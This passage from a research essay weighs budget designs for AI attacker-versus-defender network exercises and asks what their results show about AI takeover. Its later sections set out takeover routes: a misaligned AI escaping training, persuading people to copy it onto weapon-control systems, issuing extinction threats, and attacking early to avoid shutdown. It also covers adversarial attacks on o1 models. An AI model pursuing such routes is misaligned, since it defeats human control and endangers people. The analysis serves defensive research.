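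Equal budgets are also easy to repeat, since another laboratory can reproduce "10 million tokens each" more reliably than "what a criminal gang could afford". But a model's performance can change even when the budget stays the same. When Kassianik and colleagues repeated their tests with a verified account, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% on the attack puzzles and from 83.7% to 71.2% on the investigations. Anyone repeating a test needs to know its date and account status as well as its budget.

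Equal budgets require no guess about what each side would spend in practice, but they also describe no particular conflict. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that lag behind in security, points out that forecasts of what happens when both sides invest more assume that companies will invest. An attacker that spends something has an advantage over a company that spends nothing, and an exercise with equal budgets leaves this case out because every defender in it spends as much as its attacker.

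### The case for realistic budgets

People who have to act on the results usually want to know about a specific conflict, such as whether a criminal gang with an AI could shut down a hospital. A test may lead them to the wrong decision if its budgets differ from those the two sides would have in that conflict. AISI warns that a larger budget could raise a model's success rate past a threshold that matters in a risk assessment.

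Realistic budgets are hard to set because nobody knows the right figures. In the previous section, the defence at the target could have anywhere from a thousandth of the attacker's budget to ten times that budget. Under the simple contest formula, the attacker's chance of success is 99.9% at the low end of that range and 9% at the high end, so the choice of budget largely determines the result. Supporters of realistic budgets can reply that equal budgets don't remove this uncertainty, since readers still have to guess how the result applies to a real conflict. The designer can also test both ends of the range. If the same side wins at both, the exact figure doesn't matter much.

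Realistic budgets also become outdated. AISI notes that more people can afford large budgets as the price of tokens falls, so a test of what $1,000 could buy an attacker may be unrealistic within a year. Publishing the assumptions lets readers update them, but readers still won't know what would have happened at the new budget.

Designers may also choose budgets that produce the answer they want. A company that sells defence software, for example, has a reason to assume an attacker with a small budget. Designers can reduce this risk by publishing the budgets and the rule for success before the first run. Canale similarly registered his measurements in advance and named the spam filter as his primary task. His exponent for the cost of protecting larger models was 0.60 for spam, 0.40 for a password-matching task and 0.35 for classifying film reviews. All three favour larger models, but someone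 free to choose a task afterwards could have reported whichever number suited them.

### The case for a range

A designer can instead run the exercise at many combinations of budgets to see how the attacker's chance of success varies with both. The table gives an invented example, calculated from the earlier contest formula with exponents of 0.6 for attack and 0.2 for defence, and k = 5.

| Attacker's tokens | Defender has 1 million | 3 million | 10 million | 30 million | 100 million |
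|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 14% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| 3 million | 28% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 13% |
| 10 million | 44% | 39% | 33% | 29% | 24% |
| 30 million | 61% | 55% | 49% | 44% | 38% |
| 100 million | 76% | 72% | 67% | 62% | 56% |

Equal budgets cover only the table's diagonal, where the attacker's win rate ranges from 17% to 56%, and a realistic scenario covers a single cell. With the whole table, a reader who expects the attacker to have 30 million tokens and the defender 3 million can see that the attacker wins 55% of the time, and a reader who expects different budgets can look up another cell. To win half the time, the attacker needs about 15 million tokens against the weakest defence and about 68 million against the strongest.

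*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured surfaces like this for attacks on a single model, varying both the attacker's effort and how long OpenAI's o1 models reasoned before answering. In one test, the attacker filled the prompt with bad examples to make the model get a maths problem wrong, and the attacker's budget was the number of tokens in those examples. More reasoning often pushed the attacker's success towards zero. It helped much less with requests for harmful advice, where attackers often found a wording that didn't clearly break the rules. Parts of the surfaces are blank because the researchers got too few samples at those amounts of reasoning, which shows that designers may not be able to control how much of its budget a model uses.

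In experiments that Canale later reanalysed, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how much compute an attacker needed to fool a spam filter 2% of the time as the defender used more compute for adversarial training. For every size of model, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own, so attackers gained when both sides doubled. But the results for larger models were more favourable to the defender, and if that trend continued, attack could eventually require more compute than defence. Testing only one pair of budgets would not have revealed either pattern.

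The drawback of a range is that 25 combinations need 25 times as many runs as one. Each surface applies to only one network, one pair of models and one head start, so testing three head starts would triple the number of runs. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to vary the head start only at a few pairs of budgets near break-even, where it is most likely to change who wins.

A range is still the best choice for anyone who has the resources to test one, because it includes the results that the other designs would give. Equal budgets are enough for a quick ranking of models in one role. A single pair of realistic budgets makes sense when the people using the result can specify which conflict they mean and commit to the figures beforehand.

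### What evaluators recommend

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of compute and compare older and newer models at matched budgets. They also ask evaluators to document the rest of the procedure, because it can change scores a lot. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models retry questions raised their scores by 25 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by nine when they weren't. Telling the defender in an exercise whenever it loses a machine gives it similar help, which few real defenders get.

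Kassianik and colleagues argue for measuring both attack and defence in dollars, because security teams work within a budget and every step uses some of it. A low price per token can mislead. In their results, DeepSeek v4 Flash was much cheaper per token than Claude Opus 4.8, but it used roughly ten times as many tokens on the investigations and cost $5.79 per 1,000 points, compared with $2.98 for Claude. On the attack puzzles, DeepSeek was cheaper, at $1.45 per solved puzzle against $3.18. Dollars can also include paid tools, such as a $1.29 search for a website's past owners, which a token count leaves out.

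Dollars are also an incomplete measure. The totals from Kassianik and colleagues exclude the cost of the computers that ran the tests, the log-search software and human analysts' time. Prices change, and a misaligned AI on its developer's own computers wouldn't pay them. Designers can set the limit in dollars, or whichever unit suits the question, and also record tokens and time so that others can redo the conversion.

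### Does this advice carry over when there is an opponent?

Advice about documentation applies even more strongly to a two-sided exercise, because there are two sets of choices to record. Without a defender, it is enough to publish one curve showing how the attacker's chance of success changes with its budget, but a two-sided exercise needs a curve for each defence budget. In the invented table, raising the attacker's budget from 1 million to 100 million tokens increases its chance of success from 17% to 76% against the weakest defence, and from 7% to 56% against the strongest.

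The term "matched budgets" could also cause confusion. McFadyen and colleagues use it to mean that two models should have the same budget for the same task, which doesn't imply that an attacker and a defender should have equal budgets. To compare two attackers fairly, a designer would give them equal budgets and test each against the same defender, with the defender's budget held fixed.

AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve new tasks. This check could mislead when the model faces a defender. An attacker may stop improving because the defender has blocked it, even though it could do much more against a slower defender.

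In one-sided tests, McFadyen and colleagues calculated results for smaller token limits from one long run. With a defender present, this method still works for the attacker's budget, but generally not for the defender's. An attacker that captures a flag after 8 million tokens would have succeeded with a limit of 10 million and failed with 3 million. But if the defender had run out of tokens halfway through, the attacker would have faced an undefended network from then on, and the recording can't show what it would have done.

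The shortcut also requires success to be permanent, as it is with a captured flag. If the attacker has to hold the network until the end, a defender might still remove it. The agents also mustn't know their limits, and Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell theirs. Real attackers know their approximate budgets, and one with 3 million tokens might skip slow scans that it would run with 100 million. Results calculated this way could therefore be too low for small budgets.

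### A grid of 500 runs

Suppose a designer wants to measure the surface in the table by giving each side 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 million tokens. There are 25 combinations of budgets, so running each one 20 times takes 500 runs.

If the attacker's true chance of success is p, the standard error after n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 runs and p near 0.5, that is about 11 percentage points. An attacker that wins ten of 20 runs could have a true chance anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Twenty runs are therefore enough to tell a clear favourite from a clear underdog, but not to tell 44% from 56%. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Fitting one smooth surface to all 500 results would give better estimates than treating each cell separately, provided the real surface is smooth.

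If every agent used its full budget, the grid would take 28.8 billion tokens. The table shows what this would cost if both sides used the same model, at the average prices paid in the runs described earlier. It also shows two cheaper plans.

| Model | Full grid, 500 runs | Extra runs near break-even, 260 runs | One long attack for each defence budget, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $66,000 | $39,000 | $30,000 |
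| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $24,500 | $14,400 | $10,900 |
| GLM-5.2 | $13,200 | $7,800 | $5,900 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $340 | $200 | $150 |

These prices presumably include discounts for text that agents reread. The full grid would cost $144,000 at the $5 per million tokens that *BlueSTAR* assumes for Claude Opus 4.7. Computers and staff would cost extra. At GPT-6.2 Astra's pace on Zero Energy, the 500 runs would take about three weeks on ten copies of the network.

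Three-quarters of the tokens go to the nine combinations in which at least one side has 100 million. To save money, the designer could start with five runs of every combination and fit a surface to the results. Only combinations near the break-even line, where the attacker's estimated chance of success is between 35% and 65%, would then get the other 15 runs. In the invented example, nine combinations qualify, so the plan needs 260 runs and uses 41% fewer tokens than running every combination 20 times.

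Five runs can easily give a misleading estimate, so the designer should keep updating the surface as results arrive. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this kind of problem, originally developed for human perception experiments with yes-or-no trials. It chooses the next trial by estimating how much the result would improve knowledge of the whole boundary. Some runs should stay well away from the boundary to show how steeply the attacker's chance of success changes.

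The last column of the cost table uses the shortcut from one-sided tests. The designer runs 20 attacks against each of the five defence budgets, always with 100 million tokens for the attacker, and calculates the results for smaller attack budgets from the recordings. This plan uses the fewest tokens, but all results in a column of the surface come from the same 20 runs, so an unusual batch distorts all of them. The designer should also run 20 attacks with no defender, which would add 2 billion tokens and cover organisations that spend nothing on AI defence.

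None of these plans works properly if the agents don't use up their budgets. The central defender on the 30-machine network spent only $1.31, perhaps 1.5 million tokens, so raising its limit from 3 million to 100 million tokens would probably have changed nothing. In three of McFadyen and colleagues' task sets, between 92% and 100% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, while the rest ran out of tokens. To find out what a larger defence budget can do, a designer may have to instruct the defender to keep checking its work. Skipping the largest budgets to save money is also risky, because AISI considers it an open question whether low-budget runs can predict the results of high-budget ones.

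### What to report

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. A two-sided exercise needs a longer list, which the last column applies to the one-hour exercise that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran on 30 machines.

| Item | What to report for each side | The one-hour exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Tokens, dollars, hours and number of agents, with prices on the day | Time for both sides; dollars only for defenders |
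| Caps and actual use | The limit, the amount used and why each run ended | 60-minute limit; attacker's spending missing |
| Attempts | Number of runs, fresh starts allowed and feedback given | One result per arrangement; number of runs missing |
| Model access | Model version, date, account status and refusals | Opus 4.6 attacked; Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini defended |
| Head start | Preparation time, and what each side knew at the start | Both sides ran at once; defenders had the layout and passwords |
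| Targets | How many, who controls them and whether the attacker may choose | One network of 30 machines |
| Success rule | What counts as a win, whether it can be reversed and what disruption costs | Flags captured; no penalty for downtime |

The success rule should include a check that the defended system is still useful. *AgentSecBench* does this by pairing each attacked task with a version without the attack, so a defence that refuses everything gets a poor score for usefulness. Organisers of a network exercise could run the defenders for an hour with no attacker and count the services they shut down.

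## What can the results show about whether an AI could take over?

Even a fully reported exercise covers one small network, whereas an AI trying to take over would face opposition from much of the world. Its opponents would have far more resources, which is one reason to doubt that it could succeed. An exercise is relevant to takeover if it helps show whether that advantage would be enough to stop the AI.

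### The argument from greater resources

Jessica Taylor puts the argument into mathematical form in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, players compete for shares of a fixed total, and players who use the same strategy can expect the same share. Suppose one of 100 equal players is a misaligned AI. If the other 99 use the AI's strategy, each of the 100 can expect 1% of the total, so the 99 together can expect 99%.

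More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least that share of the total. If everyone else had seven times the resources of a misaligned AI, k would be 8 and they could expect at least seven-eighths. But a coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half, and a commenter on Taylor's post notes that in some games a coalition with nearly two-thirds can't get more than half.

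These shares are averages. If a single winner takes everything, an AI with 1% of the resources would still win 1% of the time. Taylor's result therefore limits the chance of a takeover but doesn't rule one out.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies the idea to the real world. He assumes that whatever a misaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much influence, in a form they could use later for whatever they decided they wanted. "Stealing" is a game theory term that here means copying a strategy. For example, if a misaligned AI has a good plan for making money, an AI that works for people can follow the same plan and put the money in their account.

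The argument holds only if the total is fixed, both sides have the same options, and the majority knows enough about the minority's strategy to match it. Taylor acknowledges that real opportunities depend on where a player starts, and that it isn't obvious how to copy the strategy of a player who started elsewhere. People also need AI that is as capable as the misaligned AI and works for them. Christiano considers the lack of such AI the most important way the assumption could fail.

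Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, wondered how people would come to hold 99% of the resources. In the scenarios that usually worry him, people fail to align AI but deploy it anyway, so misaligned AIs end up with most of the resources. He acknowledged that the 99% case could arise if developers had mostly solved alignment and someone then built a misaligned AI by accident or on purpose. An exercise with trustworthy AI defenders represents that more hopeful case.

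### How a minority could still win

A small side can do a lot of damage if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. Christiano gives the example that humans are fragile, so an AI that doesn't need living people could threaten them with an engineered plague. He points out that machines also depend on complex infrastructure, so either side could have the advantage.

Attacks that destroy more resources than they use can help the majority too. Suppose one unit of resources used in an attack destroys ten of the opponent's. An AI with 1% of the world's resources could destroy about a tenth of what everyone else has. Everyone else could destroy all of the AI's resources by using 0.1% of the world's total, but only if they knew where to strike.

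A minority can also make threats that the majority wouldn't. If agents with 1% of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the agents with the other 99% gain nothing by threatening to destroy what they want to keep. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, but could imagine it being a big problem. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, notes that such threats are possible because the total to be divided in the real world isn't fixed.

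Christiano worried less about a reckless AI that might destroy the world by accident, because causing extinction on purpose is much easier. Wei Dai replied that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

Wei Dai's main objection was that people may not be able to observe or understand a misaligned AI's long-term plan. Christiano answered that the people's own AI wouldn't need to see the plan, because it could use whatever procedure the misaligned AI used to find it. Wei Dai doubted this would work for an AI that leaves long-term planning to its users. He compared the users' position to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may see that the program is getting better positions, but can't match it without letting another program make every move.

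Christiano replied that people could ask their AI to gain influence while keeping them in control of it. If they expected other agents' resources to prove more useful, he said, their AI would serve them better by pursuing the same resources. Wei Dai thought people might know this in general but have no way to act on it without giving up control, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

Christiano's answer works better for gaining resources than for stopping a break-in. A defender has to notice an intruder before removing it, whereas a company can find a profitable strategy without knowing that a rival is using it too. The defender also couldn't undo the damage by breaking into another network of equal value.

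The majority may also fail to work together. Misaligned AIs could cooperate more easily because their goals may be simpler to state and combine. Christiano thinks people have adequate ways to pool resources, such as dividing the proceeds, voting on how to use them or relying on trusted parties. Wei Dai thinks coordination could be much harder.

Taylor's result requires little coordination among the majority, since each AI-sized group can copy the AI's strategy separately. The majority doesn't need a secret plan shared by all its members, which a small opponent could probably spy on. But defence often needs coordination, because someone has to share warnings, repair common software and send help to the right target.

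Knowing who is attacking can matter as much as having the means to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of an exercise in which people played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or someone else. This evidence comes from role-play, but Hugging Face also had to respond to a real attack without knowing who was behind it.

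Finally, the majority may put only a small part of its resources into the conflict. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on gaining long-run influence while people spend a tenth of theirs, so the AI ends up with about 10% of the influence. He considers this a one-time advantage, which the majority might take back through taxes. A fast attack wouldn't leave time to do so, and only the resources that reached the target in time would count.

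Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a working approximation. In a poll attached to his post, 23 readers estimated the probability that he is right. Their median answer was 28%, and only four gave more than 50%, though the sample is small and self-selected. Christiano adds that a large majority needn't rely on copying, because it can stop a minority from doing something harmful. Exercises between attackers and defenders can test a small part of that claim.

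### What each result would support

The same win or loss supports different conclusions depending on how the organisers set the budgets.

| Result | What it supports | Why takeover remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker wins at equal budgets | Attack was the easier job, or the attacking model was better, at that budget | Real defenders may have much more to spend |
| Attacker loses at equal budgets | Defence was the easier job, or the defending model was better, at that budget | A real attacker may focus on a target with a much smaller budget |
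| Attacker wins at realistic budgets | An attacker like this could defeat a target like this | Takeover may require many such successes |
| Attacker loses at realistic budgets | This target would probably hold against this attacker | The attacker may have other targets, more attempts or more money than the organisers assumed |

An attacker's loss at equal budgets doesn't by itself show that it would lose at unequal ones. Suppose the attacker wins 20% of the time when budgets are equal. In the simple contest formula, with both exponents set to 1, that implies k = 4. If the real target has a tenth of the attacker's budget, the attacker's chance of winning rises to 1/(1 + 4 × 0.1), or 71%. If the target has ten times the attacker's budget, the chance falls to about 2%.

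What a win shows about takeover depends on how the match was scored. Of the 23 fifteen-minute matches that Balassone and colleagues ran, 12 ended in draws. Most commonly, neither team captured a flag and both kept all their services running, so the teams scored evenly even though both attackers failed. Only three of the 11 matches with a winner were decided by captured flags, so most of the wins aren't evidence that an AI could seize anything.

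An attacker's loss at realistic budgets is the most reassuring of the four results, but even a low chance of success may be too high. If an attacker has a 1% chance against each of 100 similar targets and can try them all independently, it has a 63% chance of defeating at least one. Organisers would need about 300 runs without an attacker win to show with 95% confidence that its chance of defeating any one target is below 1%.

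### When takeover requires many successes

An attacker that wins at realistic budgets may still be far from taking over. Suppose a takeover requires ten independent steps and, by focusing, the AI has a 91% chance of succeeding at each. Its overall chance is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%. In general, the chance of completing n such steps is pⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each. At 91% per step, a 30-step plan would succeed only about 6% of the time.

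Ten steps is an invented number, and the result is sensitive to the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Overall chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps, one attempt at each | 39% |
| Two independent attempts at each step | 92% |
| Defence doubles after the first step | 18% |
| Defence becomes ten times as large after the first step | 0.2% |
| All ten steps at once, with the attacker's budget divided among them | 0.1% |
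| An even chance that one weakness opens all ten targets | 57% |
| One decisive target | 91% |

A warning can help the defenders a great deal. The formula's 91% figure assumes that the defence at each target has a tenth of the attacker's budget. If the attacker's first success prompts people to double the defence budget at every other target, the attacker's chance of success at each remaining step falls to 83%, and its overall chance falls by more than half.

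The AI could avoid giving a warning by taking all ten steps at once. But if its compute is fixed, it would have only a tenth of it for each step, and so only an even chance at each. By this calculation it would do better to take the steps one at a time, unless it expected the defence to grow more than about tenfold after its first success.

A failed attack may also warn defenders. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI might attack early despite poor odds, because it expects its developer to shut it down or because it overestimates its abilities. The post describes another AI that quietly becomes part of the economy and gathers resources before attacking. Its early steps might look like ordinary business, so defenders could get little warning.

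The assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful. Suppose there is an even chance that one weakness, such as a flaw in widely used software, opens all ten targets. If there is no such weakness, the attacker has an 82% chance at each target, which keeps the average for each step at 91%. The overall chance rises from 39% to about 57%, because success at one target now makes success at the others more likely. Organisers can't detect this link by testing a single target, however many times they repeat the exercise.

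Requiring several people to approve a dangerous action adds steps that an attacker must complete, which lowers its chance of success. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even an AI far more intelligent than people would be limited by computation and physics. Their report for RAND, as quoted in *Hardening Against AI Takeover Is Difficult, But We Should Try*, proposes controls that an attacker could bypass only by persuading several people. If each of five people independently had a 30% chance of giving in, the chance of all five giving in would be about 0.2%.

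The commentary that quotes the report says this idea is promising but may not be reliable against such an AI. It also notes that human attackers have already beaten other safeguards the report recommends. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm reached machines with no internet connection. Attempts to persuade different guards may not be independent, since a threat that frightens one guard could frighten the rest.

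A takeover might also depend on a single decisive success. The 2025 post on offense-defense balance uses the term "single domain theorem" for the idea that if an attacker can win in one area that is sufficient for takeover, the defences elsewhere don't matter. For example, an AI might escape from training, persuade someone to copy it to a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction, and fire the weapon to force everyone to obey. Even this plan has several steps. If three steps each had a 91% chance of success, all three would succeed 75% of the time.

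The number of possible routes matters as well. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* recommends several layers of defence, which make each route harder. A comment on that post objects that every dangerous technology is a separate source of risk, so aligned AIs would have to be able to defend against each of them in time. With m independent routes of n steps, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^m

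If a takeover requires ten steps and each succeeds 91% of the time, having ten independent routes instead of one would raise an AI's chance of success from 39% to 99%. If each step succeeds only half the time, the chance would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Real routes would share many steps, such as escaping the developer's control, so defenders could block several routes at once by stopping a shared step.

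### What a network exercise leaves out

Taking control of a network is at most one part of a takeover, because people could respond in ways that these exercises don't allow. The police could seize a computer, for example, and an army could destroy a data centre. People currently control nearly all organised physical force, so leaving it out of the exercises probably makes an AI attacker look stronger than it would be. That could change if the AI gained physical force of its own, such as by hacking into weapons. In the scenario that Smith and colleagues used, the AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems, according to RAND.

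Leaving out persuasion probably has the opposite effect. An attacker that can't break into a network might get help from an employee, but most of these exercises have no employees to approach. Over a decade ago, Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, and he often won. That was a game between people, so it's only weak evidence of how persuasive an AI would be.

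The law can restrict defenders in ways it wouldn't restrict a misaligned AI. The post on offense-defense balance points out that a private security company may have little authority outside its clients' systems, and that police can generally act only within their own territory and after someone has broken the law. A misaligned AI could spread to any machine it managed to hack. But defenders can openly raise money, hire people and work with the authorities, which a hidden AI can't easily do. A more realistic exercise would include the permissions defenders need and the delays in getting them.

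Defenders in these exercises also can't end the attack by switching off the attacker's computer. In reality, a developer could shut down an AI running on its own machines if it noticed the problem and still controlled the machines. An AI that had spread around the world would be much harder to shut down. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. It concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable. Many participants in the exercise run by Smith and colleagues also thought that current capabilities were insufficient and that an AI that had spread as widely as the one in their scenario might be nearly impossible to stop.

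Taking over would also mean keeping control. An attacker usually succeeds in a network exercise by capturing a flag or a machine, and the organisers don't then give the defenders weeks to recover it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI operates outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. An exercise would need a long recovery period to provide much evidence about whether people could regain control.

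People could also lose control of AI without a break-in. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that someone might deliberately release a highly autonomous AI, and that AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and political influence. Strongly defending every computer network might do little to prevent either.

### Has anyone drawn a conclusion about takeover from these contests?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a network contest between AI attackers and AI defenders to estimate the chance of an AI takeover. Research on AI systems that monitor other AI for sabotage is a separate field, and its results may be more relevant to a misaligned AI inside the organization that developed it.

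The conclusions of the network studies are narrower. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report attacker success scores of 41% to 100% without AI defenders and 0% to 55% with them. These percentages mostly measure how much of a network the attacker took, rather than the probability that it would win. They conclude that organisations that must keep their data in-house can defend themselves competently with models on their own computers.

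The *Singapore Consensus* assesses loss of control more directly, but not on the basis of these contests. It finds growing evidence that AI systems have abilities that could undermine human control, but considers current abilities insufficient for a full loss of control. It describes the evidence as concerning separate abilities, and hacking is only one of the abilities a takeover would require.
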